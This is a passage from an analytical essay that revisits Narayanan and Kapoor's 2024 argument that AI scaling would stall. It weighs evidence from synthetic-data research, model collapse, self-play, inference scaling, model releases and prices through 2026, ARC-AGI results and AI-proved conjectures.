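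This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that data never runs out but becomes more expensive. How steeply the cost rises is still disputed. Some existing text is clearly for sale, since OpenAI has signed agreements with publishers including The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media. New text would be expensive in bulk. If writers produced 1,000 words an hour for $20, another 15 trillion tokens would cost about $225 billion. That is comparable to the total investment Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to require, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. Higher prices are more likely to bring in small amounts of expert writing or existing private documents. Villalobos and colleagues left private text out of their estimate because it raises legal problems and is scattered among competing companies.

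### Rephrasing the web

Text written by a model is far cheaper to produce than text written by people. Narayanan and Kapoor held that it fills gaps in training data but cannot add volume. They cited a survey of its uses, which included mathematics and rare languages, and Nvidia's Nemotron 340B, a model for generating synthetic data, mainly for alignment.

A reader objected in the comments, citing work on rewriting web pages from five months earlier. The method of Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, is simple:

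1. Take passages from ordinary web pages, up to about 300 tokens each. With longer passages the rewriting model tended to lose information.
2. Ask a small existing model to rewrite each passage in a set style, such as that of Wikipedia or a series of questions and answers.
3. Train a new model on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, so that it also learns to cope with typos and untidy prose.

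The facts come from the web page, so a model with little stored knowledge can do the rewriting. Maini and colleagues found that a 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4 percent on eight tests of general understanding after training on half of a web dataset, and 47.3 percent after training on all of it. With half the dataset plus rewritten versions, it averaged 49.4 percent. Training with the rewritten text also reached a given quality about three times faster.

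Developers soon adopted the method. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia rephrased two trillion tokens for a dataset called Nemotron-CC, and that several recent models have used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Synthetic text made up about 40 percent of the training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, including rephrased text on maths and general knowledge. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum post on training efficiency, says this worked better than repeating the originals. Developers now use synthetic data for volume, whether or not they did in June 2024.

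How much synthetic data helps depends on what it is compared with. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than those trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no speed-up. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which ordinary filtering might also have achieved.

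Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, used a stronger baseline, a carefully filtered dataset called DCLM. Training on it gave an average score of 13.8 on twelve tests. A mix of half filtered web text and half web pages rewritten as tables with a question scored 17.2. Scores peaked when synthetic text made up 60 to 80 percent of the mix, whereas Kang and colleagues found about 30 percent best. The results may differ because Kang's team measured loss on human-written text, which favors models trained on more of it. Test scores can also rise because rewritten text resembles the tests. Tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking a match in format for better data.

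Two results are directly relevant to data volume because they involve text that filters would normally discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality web dataset with rewritten low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. In *RePro* (2025), a model trained partly on rephrased low-quality text beat one trained with the same total compute on four passes through the best original text.

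The most direct measurement is less encouraging. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again started from 200 million real tokens and added up to 32 rewritten versions of each document. Loss on ordinary web text fell as much as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, then levelled off. The 32 versions contained about 18 times as many tokens as the originals, so it took nearly 40 synthetic tokens to match one additional real token. The team got a better result, equivalent to 1.80 times as much real text with about 11 times the tokens, by splitting each document at 32 points and inserting an explanation of how the next part followed from the last. A larger model trained on far more text wrote all these additions, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge, although the team gives reasons to think this doesn't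 explain all of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong that synthetic text cannot add volume, but right that generating it mindlessly is not as good as having more high-quality human text. A multiplier below two would barely reduce the 100,000-fold shortage that Patel's Skeptic described.

### Model collapse

Training on machine-written text can also make models worse, which researchers call model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 37 percent. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents cannot learn it, and neither can its successors. Over many rounds, the text grows more uniform. Maini and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that generative models can lose most of their variety after more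 than five rounds of training on their own output.

Kang and colleagues looked for signs of collapse after a single round of training on synthetic data. Rephrased text caused no decline at foreseeable scales. But models trained only on textbook-style chapters, which a model wrote from outlines instead of rewriting real pages, had notably higher loss, and mixtures containing these chapters showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. A mixture with one third textbook chapters still overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds stayed behind.

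Variety also matters more than neatness in synthetic data. Niklaus and colleagues used two small models to turn web pages into maths problems. Qwen 3 followed the format every time in a sample of 1,000, but 7,619 of 10,000 outputs in a larger sample began with the same word. SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68 percent of the time, but its text varied far more, and models trained on it performed better.

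Developers can thus avoid collapse, at least for one round, if they base each synthetic document on a real one, keep the output varied and include plenty of human text in the mix. Avoiding it over many rounds is harder, and developers may train through many rounds unintentionally as models write more of the web.

### Self-play and checkable answers

Self-play was the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor allowed. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games such as Go and chess, learned without any human games:

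1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search program uses those suggestions to explore many continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games.
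5. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle begins again.

The data improve because the search finds moves the network would have missed, and the rules determine the result of each game without error. Generating the games takes a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to generate games for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as it did to train the network.

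Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is similar. A grading program takes the place of the rules, and training makes solutions like the ones that pass more likely. But no opponent improves at the same pace as the model, so developers have to keep finding problems of the right difficulty. The model must also succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in 100 tries, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is 1 percent. Patel's Believer therefore expected the method to become practical as base models improved. The success rate would rise from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100 and then 90 in 100, and developers could move on to longer tasks.

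The Skeptic replied that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has. Yue and colleagues found some support for this in 2025. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. Models with this training did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that the training made models more reliable on problems they could already solve but didn't enable them to solve new ones. However, the training was brief, and the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 make a low limit on mathematical ability unlikely.

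Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that domains suited to self-play would be "the exception rather than the rule", and gave translation as a task where nobody should expect endless self-improvement. In 2024 Epoch AI likewise found synthetic data useful mainly where outputs are easy to check, as in maths and code, and called success in a wide range of other fields plausible but uncertain. Patel's Believer points out that models trained on code also reason better in ordinary language, but this is evidence of transfer from human-written code rather than from practice on checkable problems. Almost all the laboratory researchers Patel talked to were confident that self-play would work, but they couldn't tell him why for confidentiality reasons.

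Patel argues more generally that a model can learn from its own work if it is better at evaluating reasoning than at producing it, even if its judgment is imperfect. He thought GPT-4 already met this condition. Epoch AI similarly notes that reviewing a research paper is often easier than writing one. One of the essay's readers asked Narayanan and Kapoor why they disagreed with Patel, since they had recommended his article.

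Epoch AI also describes how a model might write training text for a larger one. Having a model reason step by step takes about ten times as much compute as running it normally, and improves its answers about as much as ten times the training compute would. The resulting text could then be used to train a model with ten times the compute, and generating it would take about as much compute as the training itself. Epoch AI called this very speculative, because nobody had yet shown it working at scale in the pretraining of a leading model.

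Whether a fallible judge is good enough depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose a model answers correctly 10 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. A third of the accepted answers are then right. If each new model reproduces the mix of answers accepted in the previous round and the judge's mistakes are random, two more rounds raise the share to 69 and then 91 percent. But if the judge always accepts one kind of wrong answer and rejects the rest, the only wrong answers left after the first round are the kind it accepts, so the share of right answers stays near a third in later rounds.

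A model that checks its own translations will probably miss some of the errors it made, because it may misread an idiom when translating and again when checking, whereas a proof checker doesn't share the weaknesses of the model whose proofs it checks.

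## What models released since June 2024 show

Narayanan and Kapoor saw cost, as well as data, as an obstacle to scaling. They thought larger models would be a poor investment even if they brought new abilities, because cost was already limiting uses that existing models could handle. For example, an agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task, and the customer pays for every call.

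### Smaller models, longer training

Leading developers had stopped publishing parameter counts, so Narayanan and Kapoor used the price per token as a rough proxy for size. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least as good. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Claude 3 Opus at a fifth of the price, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the more expensive Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The presumably largest model at each company was therefore no longer its best.

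Narayanan and Kapoor expected training compute to keep growing even with smaller models, since a small model needs more training to match a large one. Meta used about 20 times as much compute to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as it had for the original Llama of nearly the same size. The extra training can save compute overall, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating T tokens for users takes about 2NT, so serving has used as much compute as training when T = 3D. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3, that happens after 45 trillion served tokens.

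By the Hoffmann formula, a model one eighth the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss with about 20 trillion training tokens, 14 times as many as Chinchilla used. Training it would take 1.8 times as much compute, but serving each token would take an eighth as much, so the smaller model would use less compute overall after serving about 3.8 trillion tokens.

Small models overtook older large ones partly because they were trained for longer, but the machine-learning researcher Beren argued in an August 2026 blog post that much of the improvement came from choosing better data. A model trained on ordinary web pages learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before any advanced mathematics, so it needs a lot of capacity to learn the mathematics. If developers fill the dataset with mathematics and code instead, a much smaller model can learn them. Beren added that this selection also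 makes training data more like the tests used to compare models, so some of the progress may be narrower than it looks.

### The return of large models

A reader of the essay replied that the move away from bigger models was temporary, and that capital spending suggested models would grow again. For about a year, the evidence supported Narayanan and Kapoor. In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having problems with their next models. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with roughly ten times GPT-4's compute, released it in February 2025, and soon withdrew it. Toby Ord later noted that xAI had scaled up the most but had only about the fifth-best model. He estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold before GPT-4.

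These disappointments could mean that extra scale had stopped helping, or that developers couldn't afford to serve the models they had trained. A model with trillions of parameters needs several terabytes of fast memory spread over closely linked chips. Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued that Nvidia's systems were about a year behind in providing such memory, which held OpenAI back. He estimated that the largest flagship models of late 2025 were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each probably with multiple trillions of parameters. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, called Gemini 3 Pro arguably the best model in the world that November. Ord accepted that serving costs mattered, but saw them as part of why pretraining had stalled. That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the end of scaling would be a business decision,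 though better memory chips can change that decision.

Anthropic's prices fell and then rose again with a new, larger class of model:

| Model | Released | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | $15 / $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $5 / $25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (selected users) | April 2026 | $25 / $125 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | $10 / $50 |
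| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 / $40 |

According to WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, a leaked Anthropic draft described the new Mythos class as "larger and more intelligent" than Opus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Fortune reported in June 2026 that it cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, the next most advanced Claude model. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article from the same month, reported that Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests.

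Anthropic's most expensive model was therefore its most capable again, the reverse of the pattern in the essay. But price has become a weaker guide to size. Prices fell between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 in only two months, a drop Quartz (2026) called significant. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their price depends less on total size. Anthropic has not published a parameter count, so the wording of the leaked draft is the most direct evidence that the model is larger.

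Google's record is mixed. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which is larger than Google's cheaper Flash models, was due in June 2026, but the company discarded internal versions because they improved too little on Flash, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). In July, SemiAnalysis predicted that things would "only get worse for Gemini". By the end of September, Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon 12 points above the best Flash model.

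The reader who pointed to capital spending had a fair argument. The forecasting company FutureSearch reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, called Gemini 4's training its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", and put Alphabet's capital spending at about $205 billion. In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind credited more compute and organisational investment for Argon's above-trend score on an internal index. Developers rarely attribute a gain to compute, but more compute could mean a larger model, longer training or more reinforcement learning.

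Developers are also still under pressure to make models cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52, one point behind Astra, at less than a quarter of the cost per task. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor treated the cost of a large model as a reason not to build one, but at these rates a model that is too expensive for most uses one year may be affordable the next.

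### Spending compute on answers

By late 2024, many people in the industry had concluded that model scaling was over and that inference scaling would replace it. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published that December, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor said it was premature to declare model scaling over. They argued that larger runs might have failed for technical reasons and that developers had not exhausted ideas such as training on video itself instead of transcripts. This was more cautious than the "virtually no chance" of the earlier essay, although that phrase was about reaching AGI and the December argument was about further progress.

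Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the same reports that scaling had hit a wall in a post that Willison (2024) quoted. Clark agreed that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. But he thought scaling was continuing, perhaps faster than before, if one also counted the compute a model used after training. Narayanan and colleagues accepted that this inference scaling was real and could bring rapid gains soon, but they disagreed about how widely it would apply.

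They reasoned that extra computation helps when a problem benefits from working through steps, or when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Mathematics and programming often meet both conditions. Translation is different, because a model can't work out the meaning of an idiom it has never learned by thinking longer. Early results for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fit this account. The model improved greatly on mathematics, physics and law-school admission tests, less on biology, and hardly at all on English exams.

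They also reported a limit on a simple form of inference scaling, in which a model keeps producing answers until a checker accepts one. With a slightly imperfect checker, in many realistic settings, performance on coding tasks peaked after about 10 attempts and then fell. If the model cannot solve a problem and the checker accepts 2 percent of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer is 18 percent within 10 attempts and 87 percent within 100. In that case, more attempts do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

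Ord tried to separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of the reinforcement learning that makes it possible. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much reasoning per question raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, reinforcement learning would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the first gain. However, users pay for longer reasoning with every question, whereas a developer pays for training once.

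The two methods are hard to separate completely because models learn to make good use of long reasoning through reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Ord concluded that developers would soon be unable to expand reinforcement learning cheaply. It had started as such a small share of the training budget that they could multiply it many times at little cost, but by then its cost was approaching that of pretraining. Mythos Preview's jump in scores came six months later. If developers could no longer expand reinforcement learning cheaply, larger models, longer reasoning or better methods made up for it.

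The evidence for the forecast of uneven progress is less certain for agents, a use in which Narayanan and colleagues originally found reasoning models weak. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers, the best agent scored 38 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24 percent with o1-mini. The researchers suspected that the weak results came from unsuitable prompts and a lack of reinforcement learning with real tools. They thought that fixing these problems might bring significant new abilities, such as writing a complex, working app from a prompt.

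In May 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, using 2.6 billion tokens (*Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*). The prompt was thousands of lines long, Google had not released the code, and simple operating systems are common student projects with many public examples to copy. But the researchers also saw "mounting evidence" that agents could work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

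By then, Narayanan and Kapoor were relying on a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI changes the economy slowly because companies must first build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. That could be true even if models keep improving quickly, so evidence against the 2024 essay's claims about scaling does little to weaken it.

### New problems and new kinds of problem

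Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that models can go far beyond their training data, and cited poor results on tests of unseen tasks as evidence. The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

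GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of these puzzles in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 solved 76 percent of a set that was not public, and 88 percent with 172 times as much computation. The increase from 76 to 88 percent came from inference scaling alone, since the model was the same. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, so it had already seen the format.

Chollet's organisation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, on which early reasoning models scored a few percent. xAI's Grok 4 reached about 16 percent that July, and Google's Gemini 3 reached 45 percent in November in the mode that uses the most computation. xAI had made Grok 4 by training Grok 3 further with reinforcement learning, using about as much compute as it had used for pretraining. A larger pretrained model therefore can't explain Grok 4's gain, though it might explain some of Gemini 3's if Nesov is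 right about that model's size.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 with small interactive games without instructions. The leading models at the time scored below 1 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models, so the launch scores are a poor guide to what models could do by December.

Another reader of the essay had objected that outsiders can't inspect training data, so a new ability might only reflect text that a developer had added. Open problems in mathematics offer another test of novelty, because a model can't have copied the proof of an unsolved problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science since 2002. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, finding solutions even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as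 solving the hardest problems in NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof contains a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

In his newsletter, Jack Clark described a similar case, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture by the company Physical Superintelligence. The conjecture implies that, for problems without special structure, an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one on most inputs without looking up vastly more data. Clark saw the work as a preview of "mostly automated synthetic researchers" extending what is known.

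These proofs rule out the strong claim that language models only remix their training data. They don't refute a narrower version of the essay's view, because proving theorems is a familiar kind of task even when the theorem is new. Models have been trained on many proofs, and developers can train them on many more problems with checkable answers. ARC-AGI comes closer to testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar kind of task from a few examples, at least until developers train on similar puzzles.

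The results also provide little evidence about model scaling alone, because the systems behind them drew on pretraining, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and sometimes teams of agents. Only the companies that build leading models could isolate the effect of size in them, by training models of several sizes in the same way and giving each the same amount of computation to work on the problems.

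### What executives said about AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that chief executives were "greatly tamping down AGI expectations". When a reader asked which of them had predicted AGI in three years, the reply in the comments named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. Other readers found some supporting evidence, such as Amodei's speculation in August 2023 that human-level AI "could happen in two or three years". But Amodei was hardly lowering expectations on 26 June 2024, the day before the essay appeared, when he said in an interview that 2026 "will be crazy".

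Any restraint had ended by January 2025, when Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 he was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that Musk had been making the same claim since January. Anthropic said its Claude models might soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

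In December 2024, Narayanan and colleagues gave a good reason to discount such statements. They urged readers to stop deferring to industry leaders, who have money at stake and know at most a few months more than outsiders. Ilya Sutskever, for example, promoted scaling while OpenAI was raising money for it, then emphasised its limits after founding a company with much less to spend. By the same reasoning, the executives' caution in mid-2024 was weak evidence that scaling was running out. Anyone who counts that caution in the essay's favour would also have to count the executives' later confidence against it.

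Google's statements in late 2026 about AI's role in its research are difficult to interpret. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's progress. Both statements could be true if AI's help was recent or affected only some stages of the work.

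A person can also expect AGI without expecting scaling alone to produce it. In an interview that Turing Post discussed, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called Gemini "a key component" of an eventual AGI system. He said the same of world models, which learn to simulate an environment, and was working on better memory and reliability.
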